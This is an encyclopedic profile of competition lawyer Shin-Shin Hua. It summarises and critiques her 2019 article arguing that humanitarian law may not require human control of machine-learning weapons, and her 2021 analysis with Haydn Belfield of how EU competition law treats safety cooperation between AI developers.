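# Shin-Shin Hua: competition lawyer and writer on AI governance

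## Hua's career and the competition law behind her work

Shin-Shin Hua is a competition and technology lawyer who writes on artificial intelligence (AI) governance. She has represented companies before the European Commission, the EU's executive body and main competition authority, and has been a research affiliate of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a University of Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival. She wrote her main work on AI with Haydn Belfield, a researcher at CSER. It concerns competition law (called antitrust in the US), which protects rivalry between companies. Hua and Belfield ask when that law hinders AI companies that want to cooperate on safety, and whether it can still restrain those companies as their technology advances.

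The idea of a race connects competition law to AI risk. As *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) describes it, the first groups to build very advanced AI could gain extreme power and wealth, which gives every developer a reason to trade away safety or transparency for a better chance of winning. Researchers in AI governance have therefore proposed that developers cooperate, for example by sharing accident reports, agreeing on common standards or even, as OpenAI promised in 2018, ceasing to compete with a safety-conscious rival that is close to success. A competition lawyer would see legal risk in these proposals, since a promise between rivals not to compete is close to the core of what EU competition law forbids. Even without a fine, the law can deter useful safety agreements, because a company may stay out of one if nobody can tell it whether the agreement is lawful.

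Hua and Belfield rely largely on other researchers, including Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, for the claim that cooperation is needed, and spend little time defending it. They assume that their readers want competition law upheld and the cooperation to succeed, and they state that they do not weigh the benefits of competition law for AI governance against its drawbacks. They say little in the 2021 article against the view that rivalry itself makes AI safer, and they support it in one respect by observing that companies already compete on how responsible their AI is and that those falling short can suffer commercially.

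### Training and practice

Hua read law at Peterhouse, a Cambridge college, and then took an Advanced Masters in Public International Law at Leiden University in the Netherlands, graduating cum laude. Public international law governs relations between states, including how they fight wars, and her first article on AI belongs to that field. In it Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, writes alone, about weapons that learn from experience, and thanks a Leiden professor of humanitarian law for his guidance. (The journal's page headers say 2019 and the copyright line 2020.)

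Hua is a competition lawyer who worked at the London office of Cleary Gottlieb Steen & Hamilton, an international law firm, and had moved in-house to BT, the British telecoms group, by the time the weapons article appeared. According to a footnote in the 2021 article, she and Belfield together have nine years' experience representing clients "such as NVIDIA, Google, Samsung and Sony" before the Commission and other regulators, and seven years' experience in policy work, especially on catastrophic risk and advanced AI. The footnote does not divide the years between them, but their biographies identify Hua as the lawyer and Belfield as the policy researcher.

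Hua's affiliation with CSER began in January 2020, according to her undated entry in The Org, an online staff directory. On her profile page, CSER says she studies how competition policy "affects the strategic landscape for AI risk".

Her later career is less clear. The 2023 paper with Belfield gives her affiliation as the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre on AI in which Cambridge takes part, and the directory The Org lists her as an Associate Fellow there. The Org also lists her as Senior Competition & Regulatory Lawyer at Openreach, the BT subsidiary that runs much of Britain's broadband network, and as Assistant Director in the Digital Markets Unit of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator. It gives no dates for these last two posts, so neither can be assumed to be current.

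In the CMA post, Hua would have worked for the regulator. The CMA used that unit to prepare for new responsibilities that Parliament gave it in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. According to the CMA's *How the UK's digital markets competition regime works*, the new rules apply only to the largest technology firms, those the CMA designates as having "strategic market status".

### The work with Belfield

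Belfield studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oriel College, Oxford, worked as a senior parliamentary researcher for a member of Britain's shadow cabinet, and advised on policy for Oxford's Global Priorities Project before joining CSER. Most of his more than 40 publications deal with the security implications of AI, according to his University of Cambridge staff profile, *Haydn Belfield*. So he knew the cooperation proposals that AI researchers were discussing, while Hua knew the case law and how the Commission handles cases.

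Hua's and Belfield's fields overlapped somewhat. Belfield had already written an unpublished manuscript in March 2019 on antitrust objections to the Windfall Clause, a proposed commitment by AI companies to give away part of any extremely large profits. The joint article also uses Hua's article on weapons as its source for explaining machine learning.

*AI & Antitrust* came out in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology* in spring 2021. It examines fourteen forms of cooperation, and its authors announced a companion piece on other parts of competition law. On 18 August 2022 they published a short essay on Verfassungsblog, *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios*, and a paper on enforcement followed in 2023. *AI & Antitrust* treats competition law mainly as an obstacle that careful drafting could get around. The later essay describes it as a tool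 that "could both help or hinder" the other aims of AI governance, and mostly discusses whether regulators could still use it against very capable AI companies.

Belfield covered both halves in a 2022 talk at Effective Altruism Global in San Francisco, a conference of the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. He introduced antitrust to newcomers, explained the fourteen forms of cooperation and ways to structure them, and then argued, according to CSER's summary, that antitrust is an important tool across a range of scenarios for AI development. Hua appeared the same year at CSER's conference on catastrophic risk. CSER names her in the videos from the conference's third day, alongside Jenty Kirsch-Wood, James Ginns and Max Stauffer.

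### Why the law protects rivalry

Suppose two makers of child car seats each plan to launch a new model in the spring. Over lunch, their managers agree to wait until autumn so that both companies can run more crash tests. Neither company pays the other, and the motive is decent.

Parents still lose out, because they wait six months for a better seat. In the meantime, neither company has much reason to cut the price of its old model, since neither has to fear losing customers to the other's new one. Hua and Belfield write that competition normally brings lower prices, better products, more innovation, greater efficiency and less concentration of power than monopoly. Much of this comes from what they call strategic uncertainty, which the lunch removed. A company that does not know what its rival will do next has to keep improving.

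Competition authorities usually measure harm by its effect on consumers rather than on society as a whole. Some critics dispute this focus and want the law to consider sustainability or the political power of large companies. *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Law*, a scholarly chapter, describes preventing distortions of competition as the constant goal of EU law and treats protecting competition as a means. The dispute matters for safety agreements because many of the people an AI accident could hurt are not the developer's customers.

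### What Article 101(1) prohibits

The main EU rule on agreements, Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, prohibits agreements, decisions and "concerted practices" between undertakings that are capable of affecting trade between EU member states and whose object or effect is to prevent, restrict or distort competition within the EU. The effect on competition must also be appreciable.

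An undertaking is any person or body that offers goods or services on a market. A non-profit counts as one if private companies provide the same service or could do so. Hua and Belfield expect the law to treat the Partnership on AI, an association of technology companies, campaign groups and academics, as an undertaking. A parent company and its subsidiary cannot breach Article 101(1) by agreeing with each other, because the rule covers only agreements between independent undertakings.

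An agreement doesn't need a contract or anything in writing. The test is whether the companies shared an intention to behave in a certain way, and EU authorities and courts have found agreements in gentlemen's agreements and simple understandings. Partial and conditional deals struck during a negotiation count too. "Concerted practice" covers companies that make no commitment but knowingly cooperate instead of running the risks of competition. The car-seat lunch plainly produced an agreement, and it would have done so even if one company had launched in April after all, because an agreement that nobody carries out is still an agreement. Promises about AI could therefore count as agreements now, even if they would take effect only years from now.

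Sometimes the authority must also define the relevant market, meaning the products that customers regard as interchangeable and the area in which sellers compete on similar terms. The standard test is to imagine a small but lasting price rise of 5 to 10 percent. If enough customers would switch to another product to make the rise unprofitable, that product belongs in the market. The test works tolerably well for car seats but badly for AI, where products change quickly and the one in question may still be a research project. Not every case under Article 101(1) requires a market definition, and Hua and Belfield provide one only where their analysis depends on it.

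An agreement between two American companies falls under Article 101(1) if it has the necessary effect in the EU. Hua and Belfield think an agreement between large AI companies will nearly always have that effect, because the companies sell worldwide. Since Brexit, the UK has applied a very similar rule of its own to agreements that affect only the UK market, though its courts can depart from European case law.

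Under the phrase "object or effect", an authority can establish a breach in two ways. A restriction by object is an agreement so harmful by nature that the authority need not prove its effect on the market. Price fixing is the classic case. Hua and Belfield also list limits on output or sales, payments to a competitor to delay a launch, and exchanges of information that reduce uncertainty about what a competitor will do. If the object is unclear, the authority must show a restriction by effect, which requires a fuller study of the market.

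Our two managers didn't pay each other, but they held back sales and told each other their launch dates, so an authority would probably find a restriction by object. The extra crash tests alone would not change its decision. If the companies had shared a test laboratory but not their launch dates, the authority would have had to look for actual or likely harm, for instance by checking whether sharing so many costs had left them little room to undercut each other.

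Lawyers also distinguish between horizontal agreements, which are made between rivals, and vertical ones, which are made between a supplier and its customer. They generally regard horizontal agreements as more serious because rivals can profit from each other's price rises. If one seat maker raises its prices, some parents go to the other, which may then raise its own. Companies in a supply chain usually want to hold each other's prices down, because if the fabric supplier raises its prices, for example, the seat maker's costs go up. The proposals in AI governance mostly involve rivals, and Hua and Belfield analyse only those.

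### When a restriction is lawful anyway

Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that restricts competition if its benefits meet four conditions. The companies have to prove all of them:

1. The agreement improves the production or distribution of goods, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. The restrictions are indispensable to achieving it.
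4. The agreement does not allow the companies to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

To meet the first condition, the companies must say what the benefit is, how the agreement causes it, how large and likely it is, and when it will arrive. Good intentions are not enough. Authorities find such claims more plausible when the partners contribute different things, such as one company's knowledge of materials and another's crash simulations. Two seat makers that only agree to wait are not combining anything. They would need evidence that the delay led to more testing and safer seats, and that the added safety is worth more to parents than what they lost in choice and price.

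The car-seat agreement would most likely fail the indispensability condition. Either company could have tested for longer on its own, and an authority would ask why it needed its rival's promise. The companies could answer that whichever one waited alone would lose the season's sales to the other, so without a promise neither would wait. The same argument is made about races in AI, and it is a serious one. An authority could reply that the companies might have agreed on a common crash standard and left each to launch as soon as its seat passed, which would have protected children while restricting competition less. Much of *AI & Antitrust* is a search for less restrictive alternatives of this kind.

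Whether an agreement eliminates competition depends on who else is in the market or could enter it. If two seat makers agree to wait while ten others keep selling, the agreement doesn't do much damage to competition. But if there are no other makers and barriers to entry are high, the agreement can't be exempted, however safe the seats turn out to be. Safety agreements among AI developers could have trouble meeting this condition, because an agreement that covers all of the few leading companies does the most to limit a race but also leaves the least competition outside it.

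In theory, even a restriction by object can qualify for exemption, though companies usually find it hard to make the case. Hua and Belfield compare Article 101(3) with the American "Rule of Reason", under which courts weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. But under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American counterpart of Article 101(1), agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output are unlawful without any weighing, whereas EU law leaves them a slim theoretical chance of exemption.

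Companies do not have to justify an agreement individually if it meets the terms of a block exemption, an EU regulation that makes a whole category of agreements automatically valid. The Commission also accepts in its guidelines that cooperation between competitors can spread risk, pool know-how and bring innovations to market faster. An agreement that breaches Article 101(1) and does not qualify for an exemption is void, and the Commission can fine each company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

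Conduct that complies with Article 101 may still be subject to other branches of competition law. Abuse of dominance is unlawful conduct by a company that already has great market power, and it requires no agreement with anyone. Merger control lets authorities examine mergers and acquisitions and block those that would harm competition or attach conditions to them. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules in advance for the largest digital platforms, the "gatekeepers", so that the Commission does not have to wait for harm and then prove it case by case. The DMA was still a proposal when Hua and Belfield published their 2021 article.

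## The 2019 article on machine learning weapons and human control

In a 2019 article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Law*, Hua asks whether international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict, requires humans to control weapons that use machine learning. She argues that it may not, and that human control of some future weapons could lead to civilian deaths. She may not hold this position today.

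### Weapons that keep learning

The article covers weapons that select targets and use force on their own, whether or not a supervisor can override them. It excludes weapons that fire only on human command. Military theorists divide a decision into four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. Machines have long done much of the observing, and remote warfare has automated much of the delivery of force. Hua is interested in a weapon that would also orient and decide, weighing the possible courses of action and choosing one. Commanders normally draw on their experience to do this.

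Hua was writing about future weapons, since deep learning in 2019 helped human operators recognise targets but did not choose targets for them. She accepts that preparing a system for every eventuality might take "impossibly" large amounts of data.

A simple automatic weapon follows if-then rules, so its makers know how it will respond to a given input. A learning system finds patterns in data and changes itself accordingly. With deep learning, which processes raw data through networks loosely modelled on the brain, even the engineers may be unable to explain a particular output. With reinforcement learning, the system improves by trial and error in the environment where it operates, so it keeps learning while in use. Hua's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go purely by playing against itself. It soon far surpassed human players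 and found moves they had not considered. In a weapon, the same ability would make behaviour hard to predict or explain.

### The case for prohibition

Critics of machine learning weapons start from an old idea in IHL that whoever uses a weapon must be able to control its effects. The International Court of Justice relied on this idea in 1996 when it called nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with rules against indiscriminate harm. The critics argue that if nobody can foresee what a learning weapon will do or understand why it did it, nobody meaningfully controls it, and states should prohibit it.

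No treaty contains the phrase "meaningful human control". The British campaign group Article 36 coined it in 2013, and it has no agreed definition. The version that Hua mainly argues against comes from *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper that Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote for UN talks in 2016. They start from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses "fire" in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. They would therefore require a human legal judgement on each attack, so a weapon could not move from one attack to the next by itself. They fear that a commander who approves only the general plan will know too little about the time and place of each strike to predict its results.

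Hua treats meaningful human control as a guide to designing and using weapons so that they comply with existing IHL. She prefers this to treating control as a new principle of IHL, as some writers do, because she doubts that states will accept new binding rules. Much of her conclusion follows from this choice, because if control matters only as a means to compliance, a weapon that complies better without it doesn't need it.

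### What IHL requires of an attacker

If an ammunition depot stands at the edge of a village, the principle of distinction allows an attacker to aim at the depot but not at the villagers or their homes. Proportionality forbids the attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precautions in attack are the practical steps that put both principles into effect, such as checking that the building still holds ammunition, using a smaller bomb, or striking when the road is empty.

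Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the treaty that sets out these precautions, begins with a duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects. Hua builds her analysis on this duty because the more specific precautions follow from it. The treaty doesn't define "constant care". A committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia wrote in 2000 that the obligation to do everything feasible is "high but not absolute", and commanders keep some discretion. Hua also finds little guidance in the Tallinn Manual, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, beyond advice to consult technical specialists. None of these sources establishes how much human control, if any, a learning weapon must have.

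### Why human control might not help

Since the text does not settle the matter, Hua turns to the purpose of the duty of constant care, which is to spare civilians. She would therefore judge any precaution, including human approval, by whether it helps spare them.

She then argues that a learning weapon might make better legal judgements than people. Intelligence data can overwhelm human analysts, and orders and reports take time to pass between headquarters and the field. A system that processed the data quickly and revised its plans continuously could avoid those delays. It might also distinguish combatants from civilians more accurately, for instance by facial recognition, and estimate collateral damage better. Hua presents these benefits as possibilities, and her evidence for them is thin. AlphaGo Zero could learn from millions of games because each one ended in a clear win or loss, but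 a weapon gets no comparable feedback after a strike on whether the civilian harm was excessive.

Her case against supervision is stronger. A supervisor who knows less than the machine and has seconds to react cannot do much more than agree with it. With an if-then system, a person might notice an irregular step and stop the attack, but with an opaque system they would get no such warning. The US Defense Department has funded research into systems that can explain their decisions, but Hua points out that the explanations are incomplete and take time to read. Roff and Moyes also reject the uninformed press of a button, but they conclude that the human needs more understanding, while Hua concludes that no human could understand some systems well enough.

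Hua also argues that human intervention, even where it is possible, may make things worse. She goes further than the legal scholar Peter Margulies, who would have a weapon request human review in risky settings such as cities and let humans override it at any time. Margulies accepts that a human need not step in if the machine does the job as well or better, but Hua objects to making the override compulsory.

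Hua gives the example of a learning weapon that plans to strike target X, which would kill ten civilians. A supervisor switches to target Y because it seems more obviously lawful, assuming that the situation fits a familiar pattern when some of the facts are different. Hua concludes that constant care would require insulating the weapon from human control. As printed, however, striking Y causes *fewer* than ten casualties, in which case the supervisor saved lives. The argument works only if Y causes more than ten, which is presumably what she meant.

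Even with that correction, the example covers only a case where the machine is right and the human is wrong. An override rule also applies when the machine is wrong and the human is right. Suppose a weapon plans 100 strikes and five are terrible mistakes. A supervisor who stops four of the mistakes and spoils two good plans is probably worth having, but one who stops a single mistake and spoils twenty good plans probably isn't. Margulies calls it an empirical question whether human input protects civilians or adds to the risk, and Hua agrees, but she has no data on how often supervisors of such weapons would err in each direction. Her example shows that an override could do harm, but not that removing it would be safer overall. She does not claim that removing it would be safer in every case, and she asks for a case-by-case analysis instead of a blanket rule.

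### Control through design and testing

Hua replaces supervision with a test from another legal scholar, Alan Schuller, which asks whether it is reasonably predictable that the weapon will comply with IHL. If the person deploying the weapon can reasonably predict that it will, nobody has to approve the individual strikes. Programming alone can provide the necessary control, and designers can also limit the damage a weapon is physically able to do. The weapon may be unpredictable in ways that do not affect its compliance with the law. But Schuller would not let anyone delegate targeting so completely that humans could no longer ensure that the weapon meets the test.

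Hua makes two additions, one of which concerns the weapon's operators. Operators can trust an automated system despite plain signs of failure, a tendency known as automation bias, which may be stronger when the system is opaque and sophisticated. They can also reject a good decision because it looks strange, as in the example of the two targets. Schuller considers how the weapon interacts with the battlefield but not with its operator. Hua therefore proposes that developers train the weapon with different operators in each scenario, and also vary the terrain, the weather and the number of civilians present.

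Hua's other addition is a higher standard, which she calls "optimal predictability". Reasonable predictability remains the minimum, but the weapon must also choose the course most likely to comply with IHL, as far as feasible. If one plan had a 90 percent chance of complying and another 97 percent, Schuller's test might allow either, but Hua's would require the second. She bases this on the principle of military necessity, which rules out harm beyond what is needed to weaken the enemy. She also argues that feasibility means something different for a machine, because a computer may be able to compare every option, while a soldier under fire cannot.

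The method she has in mind is utility theory. For each action *a*, the system considers the possible outcomes *o*, multiplies the probability of each by its value, adds up the results and takes the action with the highest total:

score(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Hua expects the extra programming to cost very little. That may be true of the calculation, but somebody must first set the values U, and IHL provides no relative values for a destroyed depot and a dead villager. She cites, through Margulies, a learning system that gave coherent answers to some questions in bioethics. Coherent answers can still be wrong, and in war the people who set the values would belong to one side.

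On this account, humans would exercise most of their control during design, testing and verification, before the weapon reaches the battlefield. But if the kind of weapon Hua describes keeps learning in use, after some months in the field it is no longer quite the system that passed the tests. She does not say when its owners should test it again, or whether they should switch off its learning once they have approved it.

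### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes IHL and assists victims of war, highlights this weakness in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). It says that a weapon whose functioning changes after activation may be indiscriminate by nature, because its user cannot understand or predict what it will do. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the targets, area and duration of use, keep the weapons away from civilians, and require human supervisors who can intervene in time.

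Hua and the ICRC partly agree. Her test also rules out a weapon whose compliance nobody can reasonably predict. The ICRC does not demand a separate human decision for every shot, and militaries already use autonomous systems against missiles, radars and warships, mostly under supervision and away from civilians. In an earlier version of its paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the ICRC notes that some precautions bind "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and infers that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful. Under Schuller's test, a human still makes a decision when deploying the weapon. Hua and the ICRC disagree about how much that one decision can cover. The ICRC says that commanders must assess in advance every strike the weapon might carry out, throughout the area and period of its use, and that they can do so only under tight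 constraints. Hua would allow a much broader delegation if test results were good enough.

Emily Defina, an ICRC legal adviser, rejects that delegation in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*. She writes that human input at earlier stages "cannot substitute" for control at the point of use, because distinction and proportionality require value judgements about a particular situation. Hua takes the machine's speed as given and finds supervision meaningless, whereas Defina would keep the supervision and slow the machine down where necessary. This is a good reply where an army has time to spare, but it works less well against an incoming missile, where even the ICRC accepts a good deal of autonomy.

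Hua's 2019 article answers the claim that human control is always necessary by arguing that the law requires care for civilians, and that control is only one way of providing it. It offers less of an answer to the view that making the judgement is itself part of a human's legal duty, however well a machine might do it.

### Accountability and dignity

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) list three arguments against letting machines select and attack targets: the weapons could not comply with IHL, would leave nobody accountable, and would violate human dignity. Hua's article is mostly a reply to the compliance argument.

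Hua concedes that there may be no one to convict if a weapon that normally obeys IHL malfunctions unforeseeably and kills civilians. International criminal law generally holds people responsible only for the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their actions. She responds by focusing on prevention, and notes that criminal trials are only one means of enforcing IHL. Prevention would reduce such deaths, but her proposal might make the remaining ones harder to punish, since a commander who relied on thorough testing would have a good defence.

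She does not discuss the dignity objection to autonomous weapons, though it was familiar by then. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) had called for human control on ethical as well as legal grounds. She reads meaningful human control as a means of complying with IHL, which leaves little room for the dignity objection.

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) raise an objection that applies even if Hua is right about compliance. They accept, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons may follow IHL better than soldiers do. But IHL permits attacks on lawful targets without requiring them, and a soldier can decide not to shoot. An autonomous weapon might use force to the full extent the law allows every time. Shany and Shereshevsky regard the freedom to hold fire as essential to human dignity and to keeping some humanity in war. Optimal predictability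 would not meet this objection. It might lead a weapon to spare an enemy soldier whose death would serve no military purpose, but it gives no reason to spare one whose death would be both lawful and useful. One could reply that soldiers also use their freedom to kill unlawfully, and that a civilian who survives because a machine obeyed the rules has gained more than dignity. How to weigh the freedom to hold fire against better compliance is a moral question that an argument about the duty of constant care cannot settle.

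### The negotiations in late 2026

States have not settled these questions either. At a week-long UN conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The talks take place under a weapons convention whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

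Three days later, Spoljaric (2026) told the UN Security Council in *ICRC president* that no weapon or technology should take the fighting beyond human control. Hua's doubt in 2019 that states would accept new binding rules has held up so far, although campaigners say most countries at the Geneva talks supported working towards a treaty.

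## The 2021 article on lawful cooperation between AI companies

In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield ask which kinds of cooperation between AI companies could breach Article 101 and how the companies could reduce that risk. They mostly leave aside other branches of competition law, and do not ask how likely companies are to cooperate or whether competition law helps AI governance as a whole.

Two of their fourteen forms of cooperation, the Assist Clause and the Windfall Clause, are meant for when someone is close to building transformative AI (TAI), which would change the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. Companies could start on the other twelve now.

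| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | Suggested safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Assist Clause: stop competing with a safety-conscious leader and help it | Rivals agree not to compete | Decide alone; don't recruit rivals; move staff to safety work instead of closing down |
| Windfall Clause: give away part of extremely large profits | Companies that sign up together hold back sales | No side deal with rivals; a levy only on profits above the threshold |
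| Secure enclaves: protected environments for running AI | Rivals adopt a standard that shuts others out | Open process and fair access |
| Mutual monitoring of AI development | Rivals learn each other's research plans | Use a third party; share the minimum |
| Red-teaming: friendly attacks that look for weaknesses | Companies reveal how their systems work | Keep the information within a separate team |
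| Incident sharing | Recent failures reveal current research | Publish the reports, or have a third party anonymise them |
| Compute accounting: reporting the computing power a project used | Rivals learn a major cost | Have a third party combine the figures |
| Advance notice ("heads-up") of a release | Rivals learn future plans and may agree on a delay | Ask an independent body; give rivals no say over timing |
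| Seconding staff to a rival | Research plans leak | Strict contracts; keep secondees away from commercial teams |
| Third-party auditing | The auditor passes secrets between rivals | Real independence; no sensitive details in reports |
| Bias and safety bounties: rewards for reporting faults | A rival reveals its own technology in its report | Disclose only what the report needs |
| Standardised benchmarks | The standard excludes some competitors | Open process; fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access |
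| Standardised audit trails: logs of how a system was built and run | As for benchmarks | As for benchmarks |
| Publication and release norms | Companies agree to withhold research or products | Voluntary guidance instead of bans |

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In April 2018, OpenAI put the Assist Clause in its charter, promising to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It was worried about a race in the late stages of AGI development. A typical trigger for the clause would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

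OpenAI made this promise alone and in public. Article 101 covers only agreements between undertakings, so one company's promise is lawful if it made the decision independently. If a second developer read OpenAI's charter and decided for itself to post the same promise, that would also be lawful, because companies may adapt "intelligently" to what their competitors do. But if the two companies were replying to each other through their promises, the Commission could treat the announcements as a way of reaching a common understanding, even if the companies never spoke privately.

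Hua and Belfield base this warning on an investigation into container shipping lines that publicly announced future price rises. The precedent is weaker than their main text suggests. They write that the Commission "has held" that such announcements can be agreements, but in their footnote they report only a preliminary view.

They advise OpenAI not to contact competitors to persuade them to adopt the clause, though OpenAI may still set an example. The advice is legally sound, but it limits what the clause can achieve, because one company's promise to stand aside does little to ease a race among five.

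Two companies could breach Article 101 as soon as they reached an understanding, perhaps years before anyone built TAI. In a case about a candle-wax cartel, an EU court held that a shared intention to fix prices was enough for a breach, and that the Commission did not have to show that prices rose. The same reasoning fits the Assist Clause, which AI researchers like because a developer that expects its rival to stand down later has less reason to hurry now.

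Acting on the understanding could be a second breach. The Commission could also treat the promise and the later help as a "single and continuous infringement" if the companies shared an overall plan, intended to contribute to it, and knew or could have foreseen what the others were doing. Each company could then be liable for the others' conduct. To reduce this risk, Hua and Belfield suggest that each company carry out its promise in its own way, without discussing the method with the others.

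### Helping the leader or slowing down alone

The article's appendix lists thirteen ways to carry out the clause. A company could merge with the leader, set up a joint venture with it, or give it cheap computing power. It could also slow its own work, move its researchers to safety work, or put them on leave. Slowing down or reassigning staff in these ways falls outside Article 101(1) if the company acts alone, but a message to the leader about timing or method could bring it within the article's scope. Even a wave of resignations could raise competition concerns, because an authority might argue that the clause had influenced the employees to leave.

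Joint research with the leader needs more analysis. Hua and Belfield first ask whether such research could qualify for the EU's block exemption for research and development, as it stood in 2021. If TAI created a completely new demand, the exemption would last throughout the research and for seven years after the product reached the market. The companies could not limit output or sales, restrict each other's research in unrelated fields, or eliminate competition in innovation.

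If TAI instead improved on existing technology, the partners' combined market share could not exceed 25 percent. Developers with 20 and 10 percent, for example, would exceed the limit together. The leading developer might well exceed it alone.

Partners above the limit lose the automatic exemption, but their agreement may still be lawful. An authority would examine how close the helper was to building TAI on its own, how near the product was to launch, and whether credible rivals remained. Hua and Belfield think concerns may start at a combined share of roughly 40 to 50 percent in existing technology markets. They recommend cooperating early, preferably with a partner that has complementary skills. Cooperation removes no competition if neither company could have done the research alone.

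The Assist Clause fits this advice badly. OpenAI expected to start helping when the leader was perhaps two years from success, and competition would ease most if the leader's closest rival withdrew. Hua and Belfield admit that careful drafting may not be enough to make late use of the clause lawful.

### Why safety gains are hard to prove

The companies could still rely on Article 101(3) as a defence, but they would have to prove that the agreement made AI safer. Proving a benefit is fairly easy for some products. The Commission's guidelines give the example of two engineering firms that pool their research on a car component that saves fuel, and anyone can measure the fuel saved. A gain in AI safety is harder to prove because nobody can observe the same AI race both with and without the agreement.

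Competition law assumes that racing to beat a rival usually gives customers better products, including safer ones, so the companies would also need evidence that this particular race makes products worse. A theoretical model of developers cutting corners would probably not be enough. In a decision against MasterCard, the Commission rejected "general references to economic theory" without supporting data. An authority could also ask why closer monitoring or auditing would not bring the same safety with less damage to competition.

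Hua and Belfield suggest relying on ordinary efficiencies instead, such as lower costs from pooling resources, because these are easier to quantify. This might work for a joint research project, but it is less useful to a company that stops competing, which may have no savings to show.

Even with good evidence, the companies would face what Hua and Belfield call a "catch-22." An agreement that leaves more competition outside it is more likely to be lawful but does less to slow the race.

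Their answer is a compromise in which cooperation dampens the race considerably but some rivals don't take part. They expect some companies to refuse to join anyway. But the law counts only viable competitors, meaning those that could win the race. If three of five leading developers slow down, the other two might relax or might race each other even harder. The compromise works only if a race between two is much less dangerous than a race between five, and the article offers no evidence on this.

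### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause carries less risk because a company that signs it keeps competing. The proposed threshold is very high, for example $1 trillion in profit or 1 percent of world economic output. The company could make its promise in a contract with a trust. If the trust sells nothing, it is not an undertaking, so Article 101(1) would not apply.

A company might be willing to sign only if its rivals did too. The resulting "agreement to agree" could restrict competition if it gave the companies a reason to hold back sales. If the levy were 10 percent of all profits once they passed $1 trillion, a company that earned $1.05 trillion would keep $945 billion, less than if it had stopped at the threshold. If the levy applied only to profits above $1 trillion, the company would pay $5 billion and keep $1.045 trillion. Hua and Belfield prefer this second design, though they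 note that a company might still avoid the threshold for fear of how politicians or nervous investors would react.

They doubt that the clause would be a restriction by object, so an authority would have to prove that it was likely to reduce competition. That would require predicting how companies would behave at profit levels none has ever reached. The risk is low in large part because this burden falls on the authority, whereas companies relying on Article 101(3) to defend the Assist Clause have to prove something speculative about safety.

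### Advance notice and monitoring

After its staged release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI recommended better communication between AI developers, because it had not known whether others would soon publish similar systems. Developers could, for example, give rivals a "heads-up" before a release so that the rivals can point out dangers.

Hua and Belfield consider this riskier than most exchanges of information. The rival learns about a future product and can adjust its own plans, and a conversation about whether a model is ready can easily turn into an agreement to delay it. An authority might treat either as a restriction by object. Even if the companies disagree about the release and each decides for itself, they have still exchanged commercially sensitive information. It is safer to send the model or paper to an independent body that reviews it against published criteria.

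Mutual monitoring has a similar problem. Authorities worry most about companies sharing information that is recent, non-public, specific to one company and drawn from a large part of the market. An inspector needs that kind of information to check whether a leading developer is cutting corners, and if the inspector works for a rival, the rival gets it too.

An independent auditor can look at the same material and report only whether the developer meets the standard. But the auditor must not become a channel between its clients. An EU court upheld a decision against AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that had helped run a chemicals cartel without selling any chemicals. Hua and Belfield would also open the audit to every developer if passing it gave a real commercial advantage. If only rivals have the expertise to monitor a developer, Hua and Belfield would restrict what the inspectors see and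 what their employers may do with it.

### Standards and publication norms

Common safety standards are usually lawful because they help customers compare products and let companies compete on the same measure. A voluntary standard that competes with several others probably falls outside Article 101(1). A standard likely to dominate the market can also fall outside that provision if companies are free to depart from the standard, competitors can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, and everyone can use it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

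Hua and Belfield apply these conditions to the Partnership on AI. Its standards were voluntary and freely available, and it consulted the public. But outsiders could not easily tell how it reached decisions or what it did with their comments, so Hua and Belfield recommend that it publish its procedure.

Companies may agree on publication norms that serve as guidance, such as a checklist for assessing dangerous research or a panel of experts whom authors can consult. If they agree not to publish certain research or release certain products, they are limiting output, and an authority could find a restriction by object. Hua and Belfield suggest publishing a redacted version or sharing the work with a trusted circle instead. They also warn that established companies could skew the definition of "dangerous" against a newcomer, which seems a real possibility when those companies employ most of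 the experts.

### Changes in EU law since 2021

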